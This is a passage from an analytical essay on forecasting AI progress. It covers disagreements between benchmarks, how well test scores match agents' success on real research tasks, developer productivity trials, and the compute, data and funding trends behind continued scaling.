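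The measures diverge more clearly for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about three hours but found no real improvement to NanoGPT at any budget. METR's ordinary tasks have known solutions, whereas people had already spent two years removing the easy inefficiencies from NanoGPT. AI had also set some of the earlier records, which left less for the next agent to find. A model can therefore improve a good deal before its expenditure horizon rises above zero.

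Several of the newest models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also measured only agents working alone, so the result doesn't show how much faster people work with an agent's help.

### One general ability or several

If all benchmark scores reflected a single ability, lasting differences in the rate of progress would be surprising, and forecasters could attribute most of them to faulty tests. Models that score higher on one benchmark do tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order.

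Statisticians summarise such patterns with a general factor, the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks and found that this factor accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other. The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of benchmarks and filled many missing scores with estimates.

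Much of this agreement comes from scores rising over time. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by 2 units a year, and individual models differ from the trend in each skill by about 2 units, independently. The correlation between the skills is 0.68 across models from five years, but only 0.08 across models from a single year. Epoch AI also warns of this effect in benchmarks that span long periods.

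Zhu tried to remove the effect by subtracting from each score the value predicted by the model's release date. The leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the 95% interval for the fall includes zero. The adjustment also removes some real progress, because newer models are better.

The variation that the general factor leaves unexplained has some predictive value. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The "Claudiness" pattern in Epoch AI's data was only borderline statistically significant.

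*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure rests on just four models, so the decline needs to be checked with more data before it can support a conclusion.

Epoch AI's analysis distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the forecasts differ because in the contingent world a skill stops improving when developers stop funding work on it. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's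 focus on coding didn't produce equally exceptional performance in maths.

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't determine how fast AI is improving, because two tests can rank every model identically while one shows steady gains and the other shows accelerating gains. Zhu mentions related work on a price index built from benchmark scores, in which removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.998) but changed the index's annual rate by a factor of about 1.6.

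### How to read a disagreement

The first step is to compare only models that have results on both measures, using the same harness and budget as far as possible. This step also excludes results near a ceiling or floor. It would exclude GPT-5's expenditure horizon of zero, because nobody can calculate a growth rate from zero. If the measures then agree, the original disagreement came from how the tests were run or which results were compared.

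Next, the forecaster should put the measures on comparable scales. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. With the slopes given earlier, a model that scores 50% on WeirdML and on ARC-AGI and then gains 14 ECI points should reach about 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI. Gains of 25 points on WeirdML and 45 on ARC-AGI are therefore consistent with each other. For time horizons, the forecaster should compare doublings over the same range of task lengths, because a doubling at 10 minutes may represent less progress than one at 2 hours.

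If a gap remains, developers most likely trained for one skill more than the other. They seldom disclose this, and METR couldn't find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained models on NanoGPT. Forecasters can still look for indirect evidence, such as whether a computer can score the task cheaply and whether developers advertise their results on it. A new test of an unusual skill, with no examples in the training data, would be better evidence. If models improve on it as fast as on familiar tests, the general ability explains most of their improvement.

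Where the gap seems real, each skill needs its own forecast, but a forecast based on a short series should also use the general rate of progress. Suppose a skill has gained 8 points a year, with a standard error of 4, while the general rate is 15 and skills typically differ from it by about 4. The two rates should then get equal weight, so the best estimate is 11.5 points a year, or 23 points over two years. The skill's own trend would give 16 points over the same period, and the general rate would give 30. As more results come in, the skill's own trend should get more weight. For a job that requires both a fast-improving skill and a slow-improving one, the forecast should be based on the slower skill.

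## Test scores compared with results in real work

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. The most important question for a forecaster is whether a gain on a test predicts a gain in real work. Scores that overstate how well models do real work can still give the right growth rate if the gap stays constant.

Test scores and results in real work will probably differ somewhat, because real work is messier than most benchmark tasks. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces connect to other tasks and often involve other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the task well.

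OpenAI designed GDPval to resemble real jobs more closely, using tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks. In one, the model plays a police firearms trainer and writes a report for the chief on buying new duty rifles. Experts compare the work of models and people without knowing which is which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors.

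The models did best when the prompt contained all the context. They did less well in occupations where people build relationships slowly or have to work out what a client wants. GDPval has more realistic subject matter but still gives the model a complete brief, and in many jobs working out the brief is a large part of the work.

### What OpenAI's agents do on real research tasks

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how often the coding agents that write and run code for its researchers complete their tasks. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

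Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the remaining tasks more like a benchmark, because messy work is harder to judge. If a third of all tasks were left out and agents completed only 20% of those, a measured success rate of 46% on the rest would mean a true rate of about 37% overall.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reported the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

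These rates leave out much useful work. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and OpenAI still judged success the same way, agents completed more than 70% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks, with or without help.

Success also varies widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

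| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run trained models | 25% |

Marcus attributes much of AI's recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, and expects the techniques behind it to work best on tasks like coding. But OpenAI's agents do worst at some kinds of coding. Running code and checking the result is probably not enough when the code must fit into a large system that other people maintain.

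OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers moved a fifth of all delegated tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top row, the overall success rate would rise by about 11 points without any improvement in the models. That is nearly half of the rise on two-to-four-hour tasks.

There is some evidence that researchers have been giving agents more of the work they do best. OpenAI's September figures show notable growth since January in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. But researchers had also started delegating more high-level work, which would tend to lower the success rate.

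Growing budgets complicate the comparison too. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of computing a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Some of the extra success may come from letting agents run longer or try again, just as a bigger budget can raise a benchmark score.

Google's less detailed assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end. It adds that some components are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

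### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these internal figures contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He converts models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compares them with horizons derived from OpenAI's and Google's internal data, all at an 80% success rate. For matched models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

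Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. He concludes that the charts mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work when they built their models, and he credits METR with trying to improve its tests.

His largest ratios are for the best AI available on 1 September, rather than the matched models. His conversion gives that AI an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures for the matched models, their converted horizons were 6 to 7 hours, so the choice of model changes the gap about fourfold.

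One of the three objections Naam records from critics is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, and METR's results give this some support. METR's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon for GPT-5, and 10.7 times as long for Claude Opus 4.5. At those ratios, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 150 to 290 hours, or roughly four to seven working weeks. Yet METR's reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Naam's date, is about one week. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore seems to come from the conversion rather than from a difference between tests and work.

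The objection weakens the 33-fold gap much less. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the same two ratios give an 80% horizon of about 4 to 7 hours. That is 19 to 36 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, so Naam's figure for matched models is plausible even without the ECI.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. This can't explain the gap for matched models, because that gap is between OpenAI's and Google's results at work and the results expected of equally capable models. It could explain part of the larger gap, but the ECI provides little evidence that Anthropic is far ahead. Claude Fable 5 scored less than one point higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about five points when the index launched.

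Anthropic's agents could still be much better at real research than their benchmark scores suggest. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. METR found from internal data that Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's work, but Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

The remaining objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible. An agent might lack access to a system it needs, or the researcher might have asked for something that can't work. Such tasks lower any agent's success rate and especially affect the 80% horizon. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

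OpenAI's published success rates give a rough idea of how much this matters. The next table uses lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. For each month, it passes METR's S-curve through the two success rates after removing a share of impossible tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
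|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min to 2.2 h | 13 to 16 min |
| 10% | 60 min to 3.0 h | 15 to 26 min |
| 20% | 72 min to 4.1 h | 19 to 44 min |

If none of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon in October is 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. Assuming that a fifth of the tasks are impossible raises the horizon less than threefold, so this objection can't explain a 33-fold gap either.

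It does weaken his claim that the gap is growing. The 80% horizon grew by only 30% in seven months if no tasks are impossible, but more than doubled if a fifth of them are. At METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have nearly quadrupled in that time.

The internal horizon at 50% success grew at a rate much closer to METR's trend, becoming 2.6 times as long if all the tasks were possible and 3.4 times as long if a fifth were not. OpenAI's test results suggest about the same growth as METR's trend. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If five points equal one doubling of the horizon, that would be almost two doublings in seven months.

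The estimates for 80% success are also fragile, because the success rates for both groups of tasks were far below 80%. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would be under 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. OpenAI also tracks other task lengths, and an estimate that included shorter tasks would be steadier. Still, these figures strongly support the claim that AI does far worse at real research than on tests, but not the claim that it is improving far more slowly.

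### A constant gap or a widening one

If the gap between tests and real work stays at a constant factor, it amounts to a delay. Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times OpenAI's internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, a gap of a little over four doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would reach today's test result in about 15 months. A forecaster could use the growth rate from the tests and move the dates later by that amount.

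When the gap between test results and real work widens, the growth rate measured on tests is wrong for real work, and the error compounds. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on tests and every five months at work, the ratio between the two horizons nearly doubles every year.

Naam notes that influential forecasts expect that by next year AI will complete tasks that would take people years. The table shows how long it would take AI to reach tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, if growth continued unchanged from October 2026. The figures for work assume that no tasks are impossible.

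| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time until the horizon is 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50%) | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's work, 50%) | 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks | 35 months |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's work, 50%) | 5 months, as between March and October | 4 years |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's work, 80%) | 19 months, as between March and October | 20 years |

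The table shows how much the results depend on whether the gap is constant and on how reliable the agent has to be. The figures should not be treated as forecasts. The last row in particular depends on the fragile 80% estimates, and raising March's success rate on the longer tasks from 13% to 15% would cut that row's figure to about five years.

To tell whether the gap between test scores and results in real work is widening, researchers need comparisons from at least two dates, made with the same method and a similar mix of tasks. OpenAI's seven-month series is a start, but researchers may have changed what they delegate during that time. OpenAI could help by publishing success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, along with the share of tasks that turned out to be impossible.

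In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) had already argued in September that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks, but he conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

### From finished tasks to finished products

Even an agent that completes real tasks may not help people get more done, because they still have to describe the task, check the result and correct mistakes. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers often find errors in work that looked complete. Yet in OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power rather than go three months without the best coding agents. Asked separately about staff, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team.

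Answers like these show how useful people believe the agents are, and people can be badly wrong about that. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

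The tools in the trial included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests. That score is compatible with the trial's result. Developers who know a project well work faster than the people METR hires to set its task times, so AI has less time to save them. Their projects also have strict standards that automatic tests don't fully cover, so a model's code can pass the tests and still need a lot of fixing.

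METR published early results from a second trial in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both 95% confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers had become reluctant to work without AI and held back tasks they wanted to use it for, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helped most.

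Rising test scores would lead one to expect the change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up. That change can't be used to estimate a growth rate, because the uncertainty is too wide and the selection of tasks changed between the trials. Selection will probably become a bigger problem as agents improve, since fewer developers will agree to work without them.

Larger studies of software output also find that much of the gain does not reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

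The first two figures could both be right. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a piece of software, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls by 23%, which allows 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%.

The same limit applies to AI research. In its September account, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A coding benchmark could then perfectly predict coding ability at work but predict research output less and less well, until AI also speeds up the other steps.

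The additional releases did not bring additional downloads, perhaps because they were small updates or products that few people wanted, or because users hadn't found them yet. In either case, counting releases would overstate how much users had gained so far, just as counting lines of code would overstate the number of releases.

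## Compute, money and methods behind continued scaling

AI models have improved because developers kept using more chips, more data and better methods. This improvement can continue only while those inputs keep growing or new ones replace them. Developers order computing capacity a year or more before they train models on it, so forecasters can see signs of a slowdown in the inputs before it appears in any score.

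Suppose ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training uses it. If computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If growth in computation then drops to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold, and ability rises about 28% more slowly. On the ECI, a gain of 14 points a year would fall to about 10. After six months, the frontier would be two points below the old trend, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

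### What goes into a better model

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was growing four- to fivefold a year for frontier models. At the lower rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

Scaling laws explain why developers kept paying for that growth. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. Benchmark scores don't rise as smoothly. Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so the skill needed for a few hundred test questions can improve a lot while the average hardly changes. Scores also follow S-curves, and a model can't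 solve a long problem until it gets nearly every step right. The same smooth fall in error can therefore produce a long flat stretch on one benchmark and a sudden jump on another.

More compute also calls for more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If training sets doubled every year from then, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three years. Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text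 or generating new text with AI, but it's hard to say how well either works at that scale.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error had halved about every eight months since 2012, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

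Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute what that rate means. The older estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they put the total from all such innovations below a hundredfold. They attribute most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in efficiency. In the example above, if efficiency growth also dropped from threefold to twofold, ability would rise 44% more slowly instead of 28%.

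Since late 2024, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, the most expensive part of post-training (the stage after pretraining). It produces reasoning models, which use more inference compute, the computation a model does when it answers. The cost of training is spread over every later use, but inference costs recur with each one. If a $1 billion training run leads to 10 billion completed tasks, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each. Spending an extra dollar on inference for each of those tasks costs $10 billion.

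### The pretraining "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI staff had tested the company's next model, code-named Orion, and found that it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. They found it better with language but not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations too, and that Anthropic had delayed its largest Claude 3.5 model. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling.

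OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The scores below come from Epoch AI's ECI data to December 2025. The earlier table of record-setting models uses a newer edition of the data, so some figures differ slightly.

| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, a tuned GPT-3 | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0–111.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
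| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7–139.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.4 | 131.6–139.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, which had scored 21 points higher than InstructGPT. OpenAI's testers were right that the improvement was smaller, but the increase in compute was smaller too. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. On these figures, both steps gained between 11 and 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. This is only weak evidence that pretraining still worked as well as before, because the ranges for the two oldest models are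 wide enough to hide a real decline in returns, but it gives no sign of an abrupt stop.

GPT-4.5 did badly as a product. It scored five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which matched GPT-4.5 on the ECI and cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

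Reasoning training had meanwhile become the main source of gains. OpenAI said it had increased both training compute and reasoning time by another order of magnitude between o1 and o3, which scored 4.5 points higher. That is a smaller gain per tenfold increase than pretraining had given, even though it includes the effect of longer reasoning. The increase was still worthwhile because reinforcement learning had started from such a small budget that multiplying it by ten cost comparatively little.

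GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute. Epoch AI (2025) explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI could improve performance more per dollar by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more chips and preparation, and competition left OpenAI little time. Epoch AI treated the drop in compute as temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more again.

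Other results from 2025 fit the same account. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025, and the best FrontierMath score rose from about 10% to 25%. They say these gains came largely without larger training runs, and infer that other clever techniques remain to be found and that AI is more likely to keep improving than to plateau. That inference is weaker than the observation because the success of reasoning training is only one example of a new method driving progress when an older one yields less, and it is little evidence of how soon the next will arrive.

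The sceptics of 2024 were right that spending more on pretraining alone had become a poor use of money, and that progress would depend on something new. They were also right to worry that progress would be narrow, since the largest gains came on tasks with checkable answers. But they mistook slower gains from pretraining for a slowdown in AI as a whole, even though OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model, two months before the reports about Orion.

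### How revenue turns into compute

Cloud companies buy chips, build data centres and rent the capacity to AI developers, who use it to train models and serve customers. Customers' payments cover part of the cost, and investors cover the rest because those payments are growing.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second quarter and 84% from a year earlier. The companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. They had already spent more than $515 billion, which leaves at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter, an increase of no more than 7%. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts fourth-quarter plans at $232 billion, up 12% from its own third-quarter figure. One quarter of slower growth could easily be due to timing. Microsoft cut its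 plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, so at least some of the slowdown comes from supply rather than weak demand.

Demand looks strong on most measures. Business Standard reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year and that Google can't meet all the demand for its data centres. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it lacks the compute to meet customer demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

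The same filing suggests that AI developers don't necessarily lose money by serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year before. Serving customers took at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill. At least 66% went on training, research and internal use, which caused its operating loss.

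| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |

The revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which reports that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. The losses come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140% in the previous quarter, a pace that nobody could have sustained. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

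Falling prices can keep revenue flat while use grows rapidly, particularly when developers compete on price. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. At that discount, customers have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

Anthropic's future computing bills are much larger than its present revenue. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the company's named computing deals at roughly $800 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives a figure of more than $600 billion, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation. The totals depend on whether they include minimum payments, upper limits or unsigned contracts. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would average $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. That is about one and a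 half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### How a revenue shortfall would reach capabilities

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The company has committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its revenue.

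*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has had trouble completing a funding round. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at that rate but would run out sooner if its computing bills grow as planned.

This doesn't show that AI has stopped improving. The reports attribute the slowdown partly to GPT-6.2's poor reception, while Google's latest model, Neon, has been gaining users. When customers switch developers, the industry's total revenue and chip budget stay about the same. Forlini also cautions that leaked revenue figures often use non-standard measures.

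A fall in revenue across the whole industry would be more serious, though its effect on models would take time. NDTV Profit reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue depended on usage and that two customers accounted for about a fifth of the total. Revenue could therefore drop within weeks. The compute would keep arriving, because Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Because all its work runs on one shared pool of compute, chips that customers no longer needed could go to research, which could even speed up training for a few months.

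If cash ran short, Anthropic could first leave its contract with SpaceXAI, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and can be ended on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. It would also sign fewer new contracts. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so fewer orders in early 2027 would mean less new compute in 2028, and weaker models than the trend predicts some months after that. Whether revenue keeps up therefore matters much more to a forecast for 2029 than to one for 2027, which depends mostly on orders that companies have already placed.

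Financing could make the fall steeper. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google are both suppliers to Anthropic and among its largest shareholders. When Anthropic grows, their stakes gain value and they have more reason to build. If Anthropic shrank, the same connection would spread the losses to them.

The cloud companies are running out of spare cash. Business Standard reports that Alphabet's free cash flow fell to negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, from $24.5 billion a year earlier, and that the company plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Investors have also become less patient. Meta's shares fell 6% in a day when it raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion in October, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom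 amid market turmoil* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring Meta's debt reached a record.

Bank of America still thinks the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If that covers the same four companies, it would be about 60% more than they plan to spend this year. The bank also expects this spending to leave them $163 billion short of cash, so it would depend on funding from lenders and shareholders, who have just become more cautious.

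### Why progress might slow

Even with steady funding, spending on reinforcement learning, one source of recent gains, must eventually grow more slowly. It began as a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could increase it much faster than the budget itself. If it started at 1% of the budget and grew tenfold every six months while the whole budget grew fourfold a year, it would take up the entire budget in about a year and a half.

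| Months | Whole training budget | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 6 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 12 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 17 | about 720 | about 720 | 100% |

Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training compute budget, it can grow no faster than the whole budget, so its growth falls from a hundredfold to fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in its compute adds 4.5 ECI points, as the step from o1 to o3 roughly suggests, its contribution falls from 9 points a year to under 3. Josh You of Epoch AI made this argument in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), and thought the limit might be about a year away. In July 2025, xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

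The slowdown hadn't appeared in the ECI by mid-2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose at about 15 points a year, the same pace as before. Other developers may have had more room left to scale than xAI, or larger budgets and better training tasks may have compensated. The argument is sound for the one input, but it's a poor guide to when overall progress will slow. The 2024 forecasts of a wall had much the same problem.

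In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord concludes that a large part of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every task. He compared two charts OpenAI published for o1. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute on both, but about twice as steeply for inference as for reinforcement learning, so a hundredfold increase in inference improved accuracy as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from developers' own charts for a few models. If Ord is right, though, part of the recent rise in scores reflects higher spending on inference, which can't keep multiplying.

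The main counterargument to concerns about high inference costs is that prices are falling. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Even at the slowest rate, a task that costs ten times too much today would become affordable in a little over a year. Prices may fall more slowly in future, since some of the cuts probably came from competition rather than lower costs. High inference costs would then mostly delay the wide use of a new ability, and have less effect on when a developer first demonstrates it. They also make reinforcement learning more expensive, because a model has to attempt each training task many times.

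Power and chips set a more distant limit. A 2024 Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power supply and chip production as the tightest constraints. High-bandwidth memory is part of the chip constraint. Chips need a lot of it to hold the data for long reasoning, and three companies make nearly all of the supply for AI chips. New factories and power lines take years to build, so shortages can hold back deliveries even when buyers have the money.

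Local opposition may add to the delays. In November, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Companies can still look for sites elsewhere, but that takes time.

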